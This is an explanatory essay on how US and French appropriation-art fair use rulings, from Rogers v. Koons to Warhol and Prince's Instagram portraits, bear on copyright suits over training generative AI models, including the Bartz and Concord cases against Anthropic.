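# What appropriation art lawsuits imply for the rules on training generative AI models

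## The law on copying, and where a generative model copies

Appropriation art reuses existing images or objects with little or no change. The American artist Sherrie Levine, for instance, photographed photographs by Walker Evans and exhibited the results as her own work. In collage, an older, related practice, the artist pastes pieces of existing material into a new composition, as Pablo Picasso did with newspaper clippings in *Guitar, Newspaper, Glass and Bottle* (1913). In sampling, a music producer takes part of an existing recording and builds it into a new one. Public Enemy's "Fight the Power" (1989), for example, includes a drum break from James Brown's "Funky Drummer".

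Since the early 1990s, American courts have had to decide when an artist may use another person's photograph, song or picture without permission. The tests they developed now bear on the developers of generative models, which are computer programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers build these models by processing enormous numbers of existing works, many of them under copyright, and authors, artists and publishers have sued over this. Dozens of suits were already pending when the U.S. Copyright Office surveyed the field in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Most of the argument in these suits concerns fair use, the defence that the appropriation artists also raised.

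### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it for a limited time. American law grants this monopoly for a practical reason, so that authors can earn a return and the public gets more works.

Copyright protects expression, such as the sentences of a novel or the composition of a photograph. It does not protect ideas or facts, however much work went into finding the facts. Style is generally unprotected too, so a painter may adopt Andy Warhol's flat colours and repeated faces, but may not reproduce a particular Warhol portrait. The line between protected and unprotected material is less clear in practice, because an inexact copy still infringes if it is "substantially similar" to the protected parts of the original. A cartoon character can also be protected separately from any single drawing of it, so a new picture of Snoopy may infringe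 even if his creator never drew him in that pose.

Copyright owners hold five main rights: to copy the work, distribute it, perform it in public, display it in public, and prepare derivative works from it. The right to copy, known as the reproduction right, is one of the two that matter most here. The Copyright Act (published by the US government on govinfo) defines a copy broadly, as any material object that holds a work in stable form and from which someone can perceive it, directly or with the help of a machine. A file on a hard disk qualifies, even though people need a computer to read it.

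A derivative work is a work based on an earlier one, such as a film of a novel. The copyright owner has the right to make derivative works or to license someone else to make them. Translations and abridgements are derivative works, and so is any other form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" the original. The word "transformed" in that definition has caused a good deal of trouble because of how fair use works.

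### Fair use and the word "transformative"

Fair use is the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The defendant has to prove it. Judges developed the doctrine over nearly three centuries, starting with English rulings on "fair abridgment", and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 (17 U.S.C. § 107) without trying to define it. Congress did list four factors that a court must consider:

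1. The purpose and character of the use: what the copier is doing with the work, and whether the use is commercial or serves non-profit education.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: what kind of work the copier took from. Courts tend to protect a novel or a painting more strongly than a factual report.
3. The amount and substantiality of the taking: how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was.
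4. The effect on the market: whether the use damages the potential market for the original, or its value.

These factors gave judges little guidance. Pierre Leval, then a trial judge in New York, had ruled on two biographies that quoted their subjects' unpublished writings, and the appeals court had disagreed with him both times. In response, he wrote *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), which argued that judges, himself included, had been deciding fair use cases by intuition. He proposed that judges use the first factor to decide whether the copier had a good reason to take the material. He thought this depended mainly on whether the use was "transformative", meaning that it used the material in a different manner from the original or for a different purpose. Merely repackaging a work fails this test, but using it as raw material for new information, aesthetics or insights may pass. Leval's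 examples included criticism, parody, "symbolism" and "aesthetic declarations", a list broad enough to give appropriation artists hope.

Leval also set limits on the idea that its later users did not always remember. A transformative purpose does not guarantee success, because a court must still weigh it against the other factors. The court must also examine each taking separately. Leval admitted that he had misjudged a biography of the novelist J. D. Salinger. He had found the book instructive as a whole and overlooked that the biographer had used some of Salinger's best passages simply because they made good reading. By the same reasoning, the general usefulness of an AI model would not by itself justify every copy its developer made while building it.

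Leval was flexible about the amount taken. A long critical study of one sonnet might quote every line of it, scattered through the text, without reducing the poet's sales. He counted market harm only when buyers take the copy in place of the original, which is narrower than the words of the statute might suggest. A savage review can ruin a book's sales without causing this kind of harm. He also rejected any test of good faith. In his view, a copier who stole the manuscript may face prosecution for theft, but the theft has no bearing on whether the use was fair. The Supreme Court had suggested the opposite in 1985, and the disagreement matters again because some developers have trained models on pirated books.

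Leval returned to the subject 25 years later in *Campbell as Fair Use Blueprint?* (2015), where he reduced the inquiry to two questions: whether the copier pursues a different objective, and whether the result competes significantly with the original in markets that the law reserves to its author. Competition becomes less likely as the purposes diverge. He also defended complete, unaltered copies. For example, a museum might photograph every work in its collection so that it can prove ownership after a theft. It copies each work whole but takes no sales from anyone. If Leval is right, a developer's copying of entire books does not by itself rule out fair use.

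The Supreme Court adopted Leval's word "transformative" in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a dispute over a rap parody, and connected it with adding "new expression, meaning, or message". Lawyers in the leading cases about Jeff Koons and Richard Prince, two American artists who work from other people's photographs, then argued largely over whether the new work was transformative in this sense, as the law professor Amy Adler recounts in *An Introduction to Warhol v. Goldsmith*. The Court narrowed the idea in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* in 2023.

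Film adaptations show the trouble with the derivative work right most clearly. A film of a novel adds actors, music and perhaps a different ending, and the studio still needs a licence despite changing the book so thoroughly. If new expression or new meaning were enough for fair use, studios could film any novel without one. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who took part in the roundtable that accompanies Adler's essay, recalls that advocates of authors' rights gave this warning. The copyright scholars Balganesh and Menell observe that the Supreme Court sidestepped the problem in 1994. Leval had noticed it earlier, but he answered only that extensive takings can weaken the incentive to create even when the new work transforms the old. His answer offers a factor to weigh, but no rule for distinguishing transformations that the owner controls from those that anyone may make. Much of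 the litigation over appropriation art has tried to find such a rule.

An American court may excuse a use that nobody had thought of in 1976, when Congress wrote fair use into the statute. The official note to section 107, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 107* (2008), records that Congress had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine". European law has a closed list of exceptions, set out in a European Union directive of 2001, which includes quotation, parody and teaching. Later legislation has added others, but a court cannot create one simply because it considers a new use fair. An artist or a developer in Europe must fit the copying into a listed exception or get permission. Leval also points to a difference of principle. He describes American copyright as a commercial doctrine that aims at reasonable compensation, in contrast to the European conception of the author's right as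 a moral right.

### How training works

A generative model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with the function 2*x* + 5, which has the structure *ax* + *b* and the weights 2 and 5. Changing the weights changes the output for any given *x*. A modern model has billions of weights, and training is the process of setting them.

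The developer of a language model first obtains text. Some comes from programs that copy web pages automatically, or from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Some comes under licence, and some from pirate libraries. The developer stores this material, filters out duplicates and low-quality documents, and strips page numbers, "next" buttons and similar clutter from the rest. This cleaning sometimes also removes the author's name and the copyright notice. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed index.

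The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a passage, such as the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program compares these probabilities with the token Jane Austen actually used and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, "people" becomes slightly more likely after "There are few". Another book in the collection has a sentence that opens "There are few sights sadder", which changes the weights in a different direction. After a vast number of such adjustments, the weights reflect general regularities of language, and sometimes very specific ones.

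Many image models are trained differently, by a method called diffusion. The developer collects pictures with captions. The makers of the image model Stable Diffusion reported training it on a filtered set drawn from two billion such pairs. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The program adjusts the model's weights after each attempt. A model that can predict the noise can also remove it, so it can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture by removing noise repeatedly. Other image models convert pictures into tokens and predict them in sequence, much as a language model does with words.

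When a trained language model answers a prompt, it computes probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process doesn't look anything up in the training collection. Some products also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, but that is a separate act of copying from training.

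### Acquisition, training and output copies

A developer may copy works at three stages. It makes acquisition copies when it obtains and stores works, and training copies when it processes them to train the model. Output copies are results that reproduce or closely resemble a work. Arguments about AI and copyright often get confused because one side is talking about training copies and the other about outputs.

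In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit by three authors against the company that makes the Claude models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's copying in unusual detail. Anthropic acquired more than seven million copies by downloading them from pirate libraries, including Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. It also bought millions of printed books, had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned, and discarded the paper. It put both sets into a permanent library and kept books there even after deciding not to train on them.

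Anthropic then made copies for training. For each book it selected, it made a working copy, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenised copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. The company conceded that it could not practically estimate the total. Some of these copies last only moments, and the U.S. Copyright Office leaves open whether they are stable enough to count as copies. One appeals court treated software in a computer's memory as a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose a fault, while another found no copy where a buffer kept each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. This question probably matters little, because training also produces longer-lasting copies.

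The authors also claimed that the finished models contained "compressed" copies of their books, and the court assumed for the sake of argument that they did. This is called memorisation, where a model retains a training work in a form that allows all or much of it to be reproduced. Such a copy would matter more than a temporary file, because anyone who received the model's weights would also receive the copy.

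The public can see only the copies that appear in a system's output. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognisable characters and passages of news stories from generative systems. The court in *Bartz* had no such copies to consider, because the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users.

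Under the ruling, the same company could copy the same novel lawfully at one point and unlawfully at another. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that training on the books was fair use. It separately found that scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. It did not excuse the pirated library. Other courts need not follow this decision by a single trial judge, and it might have come out differently had the plaintiffs presented evidence of infringing outputs.

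The appropriation cases rarely required so much sorting. A judge could compare one finished work with one original, see what the artist had taken and added, and consider whether anyone would buy the new work instead of the original. An output that resembles a particular photograph allows the same comparison. Training is harder to assess this way because it uses millions of works, most of which may leave no recognisable trace in anything the model produces, and the copying takes place on machines, out of public view. The open question is how far tests that judges built for comparing two visible works can govern copies that nobody sees, and whether those tests apply at all when the model shows the public none of the works it was trained on.

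## Whether the new work comments on what it copies

A new work targets an earlier one when it comments on or criticises the work it copies. Parody is the standard example. A caricature of a famous painting has to resemble the painting, or nobody would get the joke. A hostile review that quotes a novel's worst sentences also targets the novel.

Justification is broader than targeting, which means commenting on the copied work. It is the reason someone gives for needing to copy that work rather than another, or none. Someone who targets a work almost automatically has such a reason, because nobody can mock a song without reminding listeners of it. A historian may have a different reason, such as reproducing a wartime poster to show what people saw in the streets, without criticising the poster. An AI developer who trains a model on a song is not commenting on the song, and so also needs a reason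 other than targeting.

### A photograph of puppies

The leading early case is *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 1980 the Californian photographer Art Rogers photographed a couple on a bench holding their eight German Shepherd puppies. He chose the light, the bench and the arrangement of the dogs, and picked one image out of 50. The couple paid $200 for their prints. Rogers later licensed the picture, "Puppies", to a company that printed it on about 10,000 notecards.

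Jeff Koons bought one of the cards in 1987, tore off the part with Rogers's copyright notice, and had a workshop in northern Italy carve the scene in wood. He wrote to the artisans that the work "must be just like photo" and that the woman must keep her "big smile". When her nose came out too small, he asked for a larger one "as per photo". But he had the puppies made blue, with bulbous noses, and flowers added to the couple's hair. Koons sold three copies of the sculpture, "String of Puppies", for a total of $367,000 and kept a fourth. Rogers found out after a friend of the couple saw a picture of the sculpture in a newspaper and mistook it for a colourised version of Rogers's photograph.

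Koons argued that the sculpture was social criticism. He said he belonged to a tradition, influenced by Marcel Duchamp, of artists who put mass-produced objects and images into their work to criticise both those things and the society that made them. He had picked the card because it was typical and familiar. The judges accepted his description of the tradition and were willing to assume that the sculpture satirised a materialistic society. But they ruled against him because they found no parody of the photograph itself. The copied work had to be at least part of the target, "otherwise there would be no need to conjure up the original work".

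The court gave two reasons for this rule. The first was that fair use would otherwise have no practical limit, since an artist can use almost any picture to make a point about society. The second was that people who recognise a parody know someone else made the original, whereas visitors to Koons's exhibition had no reason to think of Rogers. The second reason is weaker. The court accepted that a parodist could openly acknowledge the source, and Koons could have done that without making his sculpture any more about Rogers's photograph. The concern about limits is harder to answer, and it also arises with AI.

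The ruling did not necessarily stop Koons from making his point. He could have paid for a licence, or hired another couple and puppies as models, since Rogers owned only his particular expression of the idea. It is hard to know how an artist who had behaved better would have fared, because the court also held the torn-off copyright notice, the profit and the nearly total copying against Koons, and he had shipped the fourth sculpture to Germany nine days after the trial judge's injunction. But the judges stated the targeting rule as settled law in their circuit, and it did not depend on his conduct.

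### Parody and satire

The judges in *Rogers* had used "parody or satire" as a single term. Two years later, the Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after asking the publisher for permission and being refused. The group kept Orbison's opening line and bass riff but replaced his admiring lyrics with taunts about a "big hairy woman". The justices thought a listener could reasonably hear this as a comment on the naivety of the original. They unanimously reversed a lower court's decision that the song's commercial character and excessive borrowing ruled out fair use.

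In the Court's terms, a parody uses a work to comment on that work, and so has to imitate it. A satire uses the work to comment on something else, such as politics or manners. Because satire can stand on its own, it "requires justification for the very act of borrowing". The Court said that borrowing to get attention, or to avoid the drudgery of working up something fresh, would not be a good reason.

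In *Campbell*, the Court left room for a satire to win and a parody to lose. It said that a satirist needs a reason for copying, and added in a footnote that the reason can be weaker where the new work is unlikely to replace the original in the market. Failing to comment on the copied work, which had defeated the parody claim in *Rogers*, became a weakness that other facts could make up for. But because *Campbell* was a parody case, the Court did not have to decide what counts as a good reason for a satirist to copy.

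### A collage that was not a parody

Koons himself supplied an example in the Second Circuit's *Blanch v. Koons* (2006). Deutsche Bank had paid him $2 million for seven enormous paintings for an exhibition with the Guggenheim museum. One of them, "Niagara", shows four pairs of women's legs hanging over a chocolate brownie, doughnuts and pastries in front of Niagara Falls. Without asking permission, Koons had scanned one pair from "Silk Sandals", a photograph by Andrea Blanch in the fashion magazine *Allure*, which had paid her $750 for it. He left out the rest of her picture, turned the legs to point downwards, added a heel to one foot and changed the colours.

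The judges thought "Niagara" was better described as satire than parody, because its message seemed aimed at glossy fashion photography in general rather than at Blanch's photograph. Under the rule in *Rogers*, this should have counted heavily against Koons. But the court instead asked whether he had "a genuine creative rationale" for borrowing the image, and it found one in his sworn statement.

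Koons explained that he had considered the legs in the magazine photograph necessary, "rather than legs I might have photographed myself". The picture was typical of a style that everyone encounters constantly, and he wanted to comment on the culture behind it. He said that using an existing image gave his comment authenticity, and compared this to the difference between quoting and paraphrasing. Blanch offered nothing to contradict him, and the court concluded that he had justified the borrowing. It said it did not matter whether he could have made "Niagara" without her photograph.

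This is close to what Koons had said about the puppies. In both cases he chose the picture because it was typical and claimed to be criticising the culture that had produced it. That argument failed in 1992 and succeeded in 2006. *Campbell* explains part of the change, since it allowed satirists to justify their copying, but the facts in *Blanch* were also much better for Koons. Blanch testified that her main creative decisions had been to set the scene in an aircraft cabin and to rest the woman's feet on a man's lap, and Koons had copied neither. She also agreed that the painting had not harmed her career or the value of the photograph. Rogers was still selling and licensing his picture, and Koons had copied nearly all of it. So *Blanch* supports wholesale copying less than its language about creative reasons might suggest.

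The decision also relies heavily on what an artist says after being sued. Dorf on Law's *The Artist's Affidavit* (2006), a blog post from shortly after the ruling, mocked the idea that Blanch could have contradicted the artist's account of what went through his mind, "filtered through a lawyer's word processor". The objection is a good one, because an artist who has already lost one case and has good lawyers will know which reasons to give. The judges partly anticipated this, writing in a footnote that a clear explanation made their task easier but was not essential to fair use. That protects artists who cannot explain their work well, but it does little to identify those who have learned what to say.

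Koons also said that almost identical images could be found in almost any glossy magazine. If that was true, he needed an existing fashion photograph, but not Blanch's in particular. The court still accepted his explanation as a reason for copying hers.

### France, and the return of the demand for a reason

French judges have been less receptive. Two of the French cases involved Koons sculptures from the same 1988 series as "String of Puppies". "Naked" closely follows a photograph of two nude children by Jean-François Bauret. In 2017 a Paris court ordered Koons's company and the Centre Pompidou museum to pay the photographer's heirs €20,000 in damages. "Fait d'Hiver" shows a woman lying in the snow beside a pig with a barrel round its neck, a scene from a 1985 clothing advertisement by Franck Davidovici. Davidovici won €135,000, which the Paris Court of Appeal raised to €190,000 in 2021.

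French judges refused to apply the statutory parody exception to Koons's works because the public would not recognise their sources. They also rejected his freedom of expression defence because he had not shown why he needed these particular images. Arguing that a copied picture is typical is therefore a poor defence in France, since viewers are less likely to notice that an artist is commenting on a picture that looks like many others.

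American courts have moved back in this direction since *Warhol* (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked for a justification when a copy serves much the same purpose as the original. The Second Circuit applied that decision in *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025). The photographer Jana Romanova had taken a portrait of a woman at home with two snakes and licensed it to *National Geographic*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Romanova v. Amilus Inc* (2025), the company Amilus put the picture in an article about pet trends on its subscription website. Amilus never responded to the lawsuit, but the trial judge decided on her own initiative that the use was fair.

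The Second Circuit reversed this and ordered judgment for Romanova. Leval wrote the opinion, 35 years after *Toward a Fair Use Standard*. According to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a review of the year by the law firm Debevoise, he emphasised that the first factor favours a defendant only if the defendant has a suitable justification for the copying, and he found nothing in the record to support one. Koons had at least given a reason why a new photograph would not do, but it is difficult to see what Amilus could have offered. Its article was about pets, and many other pictures would have illustrated it just as well.

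### Applying the test to training

The simplest argument from these cases against AI developers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A use must be justified by its relation to the work it copies, as parody is.
2. Training comments on no work.
3. So training lacks this justification.

Training almost certainly does not comment on the works it copies. For example, training on a song adjusts the model's weights to predict the lyrics, but it conveys no message about the song to anyone.

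A developer might reply that the finished model can comment, but this covers very little of the copying. A user can ask Claude for a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the result may be better because the song, or discussion of it, was in the training data. But the developer copied the song before anyone asked for a parody, along with many songs that nobody will ever want to parody. A library could not justify photocopying all its books on the grounds that some readers write reviews. In some cases, courts have excused copies made while developing a lawful product, but not because the copies commented on anything.

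The requirement that a use be justified by its relation to the copied work is more doubtful. It fits *Rogers* well enough, but the fair use statute lists teaching, "including multiple copies for classroom use", among its examples, and pupils given photocopies of a chapter need not be criticising it. The Second Circuit also allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search tool, and in *Blanch* it excused a painting that did not target any particular photograph. If a use had to target the work it copies, the fairness of all these uses would be in doubt. The argument therefore shows only that training lacks the most secure justification and that the developer has to offer a different one.

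The obvious reason for copying text is that a model can only learn how people write from what people have written. It could not learn how a sentence works from a list of facts. Koons made a similar argument in *Blanch*, where he said he needed an existing photograph because his subject was what existing photographs look like. The court did not require him to prove that only Blanch's photograph would do. If a good reason for copying a type of work justifies copying any work of that type, developers can say the same about text. This is probably the most useful argument they can take from the appropriation cases.

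The comparison has weaknesses, though. Koons's reason for copying depended on viewers seeing the legs and recognising the style, but copies made for training are not shown to an audience. His reason also justified using only part of one fashion photograph in one painting about fashion photography. If the relevant type is "human writing", the same reasoning covers every book, article and song lyric in existence, and the judges in *Rogers* were worried about this lack of any boundary. A court could set limits through the other factors, especially market harm, but the justification would then contribute little to the decision.

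Authors and publishers have a sharper answer, which is that a developer does not need any given work, since removing one song from a training collection of billions of works would make no noticeable difference to the model. 2 Live Crew, by contrast, could not have parodied Orbison's song without using it. Courts are also supposed to examine each taking separately, as Leval insisted in 1990. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, remarked in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in September 2026 that ease does not justify copying.

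The developer can object that, by this reasoning, no work is ever needed, because each is dispensable while the others remain, even though the model could not exist without a large number of them. The objection is partly right, since a test that looks at works one at a time will miss any need that exists only for the collection. But a pollster also needs a thousand respondents and no particular one, and still asks each person for consent and replaces those who decline. If a developer can leave out any particular work with little loss, it can also leave out the works of people who object. And if enough older works are out of copyright, or enough owners are willing to sell licences, the developer can assemble a large collection without using copyrighted works without a licence.

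Saying that it needed a particular work would not clearly help the developer either. An artist who needs one specific picture usually has something to say about it, but a developer that seeks out well-written novels or skilful lyrics more likely wants the quality of the writing. In *Blanch*, the Second Circuit said that it had refused to find a use transformative where the defendant had only found "a new way to exploit the creative virtues of the original work". A developer would have to show that learning from good prose is different from exploiting its creative virtues. That may well be possible, but the argument would depend on the purpose of training rather than on any comment on the work.

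### The dispute over song lyrics

This disagreement about need is now before a federal court in California, in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in Tennessee in 2023, and the case moved to California the following year. On 23 March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. According to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright suits, they argue that Anthropic copied all 499 to train Claude, and that Claude then produced, on request, the lyrics, distorted versions of them and newly written substitutes. They say Anthropic trained Claude this way so that it could answer requests for lyrics.

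Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company says that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, that the lyrics came in with text collected from the web, and that the training was a transformative use. It blames any infringing outputs on the users who ask for them, and says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples in the case.

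The publishers responded on 17 August that Anthropic has no justification under *Warhol* for copying their lyrics, because Anthropic itself says it has no particular need for them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). They added that Claude's usefulness for programming or drug research has nothing to do with song lyrics.

This puts Anthropic in an awkward position, because saying that it copied the lyrics along with everything else helps to show that it was not trying to exploit anyone's songs, but also suggests that the model did not need them. Anthropic could instead say that lyrics are valuable because they teach a model about rhyme, rhythm and idiom. That would give it a reason to copy them, but would also raise the question of why it did not pay for them. *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*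 (EconoTimes, 2026), which relied partly on a Reuters report, says that at a hearing on 21 October the company described the benefit more generally, as helping Claude understand language for work in science, business and education. That is a reason for needing text, but the publishers would say that it does not explain why Anthropic needed their lyrics in particular.

The publishers argue both that Anthropic had no need for the lyrics and that it copied them so that Claude could supply lyrics. Both can be true only if supplying lyrics does not legally justify the copying. That seems right for word-for-word copies, which give the user the same thing as the original. It is less clear for new songs, which may copy nothing that the publishers own. So the argument about why Anthropic copied the lyrics depends partly on evidence about what Claude produces. The issue did not arise in *Bartz*, where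 the authors alleged no infringing outputs.

Targeting is easier to apply to outputs, because there is again a finished work to compare with an original. If Claude recites a song at a user's request, the output does not comment on the song. A parody that a user requests can target the original song, as 2 Live Crew's did. A mixture of two songs may comment on neither, and would then need some other justification for copying, as satire does. If Anthropic is right that the user makes the output, the user's purpose should presumably decide these questions. But a user's wish to mock a song does not explain why the developer copied it for training years earlier.

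Judge Lee has had trouble with these categories too. At the October 21 hearing, she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be as well, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Her remarks from the bench may not predict the result.

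In early November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs, in what appears to be a separate suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint and try again. No ruling on the 499 songs had appeared by early December 2026.

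## Whether a new meaning or look is enough, in art and in generated outputs

In *Blanch*, the Second Circuit accepted Koons's fair use defence because he could explain why he had needed an existing photograph. Seven years later, the same court ruled for Richard Prince on most of his pictures, even though he testified that he didn't really have a message and took no interest in what the photographer had intended. The judges thought those pictures looked different enough from the photographs in them. If a different look is enough, the makers of image generators have an attractive defence, since their products can give almost any subject a new look in seconds.

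### Cariou's Rastafarians

The photographer Patrick Cariou lived and worked among Rastafarians in Jamaica over six years and published his portraits and landscapes in 2000 as *Yes Rasta*. The book earned him a little over $8,000. Prince found it in a shop on Saint Barthélemy, bought more copies, and used the photographs in a series of collages and paintings called "Canal Zone". In some of them, he stuck heads from Cariou's portraits onto a crowded painted canvas, where they are barely noticeable. In "Graduation", he did little more than paint blue lozenges over a man's eyes and mouth and paste a guitar across his body. Prince sold eight of the works for a total of $10,480,000.

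Cariou sued Prince and the Gagosian Gallery, which had shown the series in New York. The trial judge, Deborah Batts, held that the new works had to comment on the photographs in some way, found that Prince had not meant them to, and ordered the defendants to surrender every unsold work for Cariou to destroy or sell as he liked. (His lawyer later said that he opposed destroying them.)

Judge Parker's opinion in *Cariou v. Prince* (2013) reversed most of this. By then even Cariou conceded that the law does not require comment on the original. According to Parker, a new work generally has to alter the original with "new expression, meaning, or message", and courts judge this by how the work appears to a reasonable observer, whatever the artist says about it. The judges compared the photographs and the artworks side by side. Cariou's pictures were serene, carefully composed, black and white,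 and the size of a book page. Prince's were crude and hectic, often in colour, and between ten and nearly a hundred times as large. The judges ruled 25 of the 30 works fair use without a trial.

The judges could not decide about the other five, including "Graduation". The photograph had shown a man at ease in nature, and the lozenges and guitar made him seem anonymous and not quite human, but they were unsure whether that was enough of a change. They sent the five back to Batts, who never ruled on them because Cariou and Prince settled in March 2014, as Hyperallergic (2014) reported.

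The advantage of this approach over *Blanch* is that an artist gains much less from a well-drafted affidavit, but it relies heavily on how the works look to the judges. Judge Wallace's partial dissent in *Cariou v. Prince* (2013) accepted that comment was unnecessary but would have sent all 30 works back. He asked why, if the trial judge was in the best position to assess five of them, the same was not true of the rest. He could not see how his colleagues had "confidently" separated the 25 from the five, and he did not think appellate judges should apply their "personal art views". He wanted evidence, including expert opinion and Prince's own testimony. That seems right, but a trial judge with more evidence would still have had to decide how much difference is enough, and neither opinion explains how to measure that.

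Parker's opinion also made little of the Supreme Court's distinction in *Campbell* between parody and satire. He wrote that his court analyses both like any other transformative use. His reasoning about the market now looks weak. He reasoned that Prince's buyers were a different sort of collector from Cariou's, citing the guests invited to a gallery dinner, among them Jay-Z, Beyoncé and Tom Brady. Gilden and Greene (2013), in *Fair Use for the Rich and Fabulous?*, warned that such reasoning could reserve the right to rework other people's art largely for the rich and famous. An unknown artist selling similar collages for $60 might have looked much more like Cariou's competitor.

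### The objection from derivative works

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, declined to follow *Cariou* the next year. The dispute concerned 54 T-shirts and tank tops on which a company called Sconnie Nation had printed the face of Paul Soglin, the mayor of Madison, with the words "Sorry for Partying". Soglin wanted to end an annual street party, though he had attended the first one as a student. The company had downloaded an official portrait by the photographer Michael Kienitz from the city's website, removed the background, simplified the tones and turned the face lime green.

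Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014) objects that calling a use transformative amounts to calling the result a derivative work, and the statute reserves derivative works to the copyright owner. If every transformative use were fair, the owner would lose that right. Easterbrook preferred to apply the four statutory factors, above all the effect on the market. The law professor Lichtman (2014) thought this might be the most important copyright decision of the year, because lawyers could now cite a court for the point that derivative works typically have new meanings and new audiences.

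Easterbrook's argument, as he put it, is too broad. A review that quotes a novel uses the words for a different purpose, but it is not a derivative work because it doesn't adapt the novel. Sag (2014), in *Even when Judge Easterbrook is right, he is wrong*, similarly argues that the shirt plainly had a different purpose from the photograph, since the photograph was a publicity portrait of a politician and the shirt was a caricature of him. But Easterbrook's objection is strong against the part of *Cariou* that depends on appearance, because a film adaptation of a novel is a derivative work and nearly always has a new aesthetic too. Parker tried to avoid this problem by saying that the same material in a new form, such as a book of television synopses, is not transformative, but he didn't explain how to tell a new form from a new aesthetic.

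Sconnie Nation won anyway, largely because it had kept so little of the photograph. Little remained except a hint of a smile and the outline of a face, which nobody can own. Easterbrook still thought the company had a poor reason for copying. He wrote that fair use does not exist to protect "lazy appropriators", and the company could have used a snapshot to mock the mayor.

The Second Circuit later grew more cautious about its own decision in *Cariou*. In *TCA Television v. McCollum*, which vLex's *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* quotes, it called *Cariou* the "high-water mark" of its recognition of transformative works. In 2021 it said a trial judge had read the decision too literally, as The Illusion of More's *Relitigating Cariou* recounts. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Warhol* that new meaning is not enough by itself.

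### Prince's Instagram portraits

Prince, meanwhile, had started changing his sources less. For a series called "New Portraits", he found photographs on Instagram, added his own comments beneath them and had screenshots of the results printed on canvas. One showed Donald Graham's *Rastafarian Smoking a Joint*, which another user had posted without permission. Another showed Eric McNatt's portrait of the musician Kim Gordon. Both photographers sued.

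Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to rule for Prince in May 2023, a week before the Supreme Court decided *Warhol*, so Prince did badly even under his own circuit's more generous law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Graham v. Prince*, Stein thought a reasonable observer would notice few changes beyond the Instagram frame and the comments. Prince said he was commenting on social media, but Stein replied that any number of other photographs would have served that purpose. Only the market factor slightly favored Prince, again because his collectors were not the photographers' customers.

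A test based on visible change favours the artists who alter their sources most. It gives the least help to appropriation art in its purest form, such as Sherrie Levine's photographs of Walker Evans's photographs, which depend on looking the same as the originals. This is odd from the point of view of art history, because the test is supposed to be the one most favourable to appropriation art.

The two cases ended in January 2024, days before the first trial. Prince agreed to pay McNatt $450,000 and Graham $200,000, plus $250,000 in costs, according to IPWatchdog's *Richard Prince Effectively Settles, Dodging Post-Warhol Fair Use Ruling* (2024). Graham's judgment, on the docket published by Justia (2024), dismisses Prince's defences for good and bars him from selling or displaying the portrait. This was closer to a settlement than to a ruling on fair use, as some news reports described it.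 Stein had told the lawyers a few days earlier that he had not conclusively decided any element of the fair use test. The judgments also do not explicitly state that Prince infringed, according to Artnet News' *How an Eight-Year Copyright Suit Against Richard Prince*.

### A tattoo of Miles Davis

Defendants need fair use only if they have taken protected expression, and it can be hard to predict whether a jury will find that they have. The tattooist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, used Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis as the reference for a photorealistic tattoo on a friend's arm. She also posted pictures of the work in progress. In January 2024 a Los Angeles jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. Naraghi explains in *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective* that the jurors did find images of the process similar enough,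 because they contained the photograph itself. The jurors excused those images as fair use.

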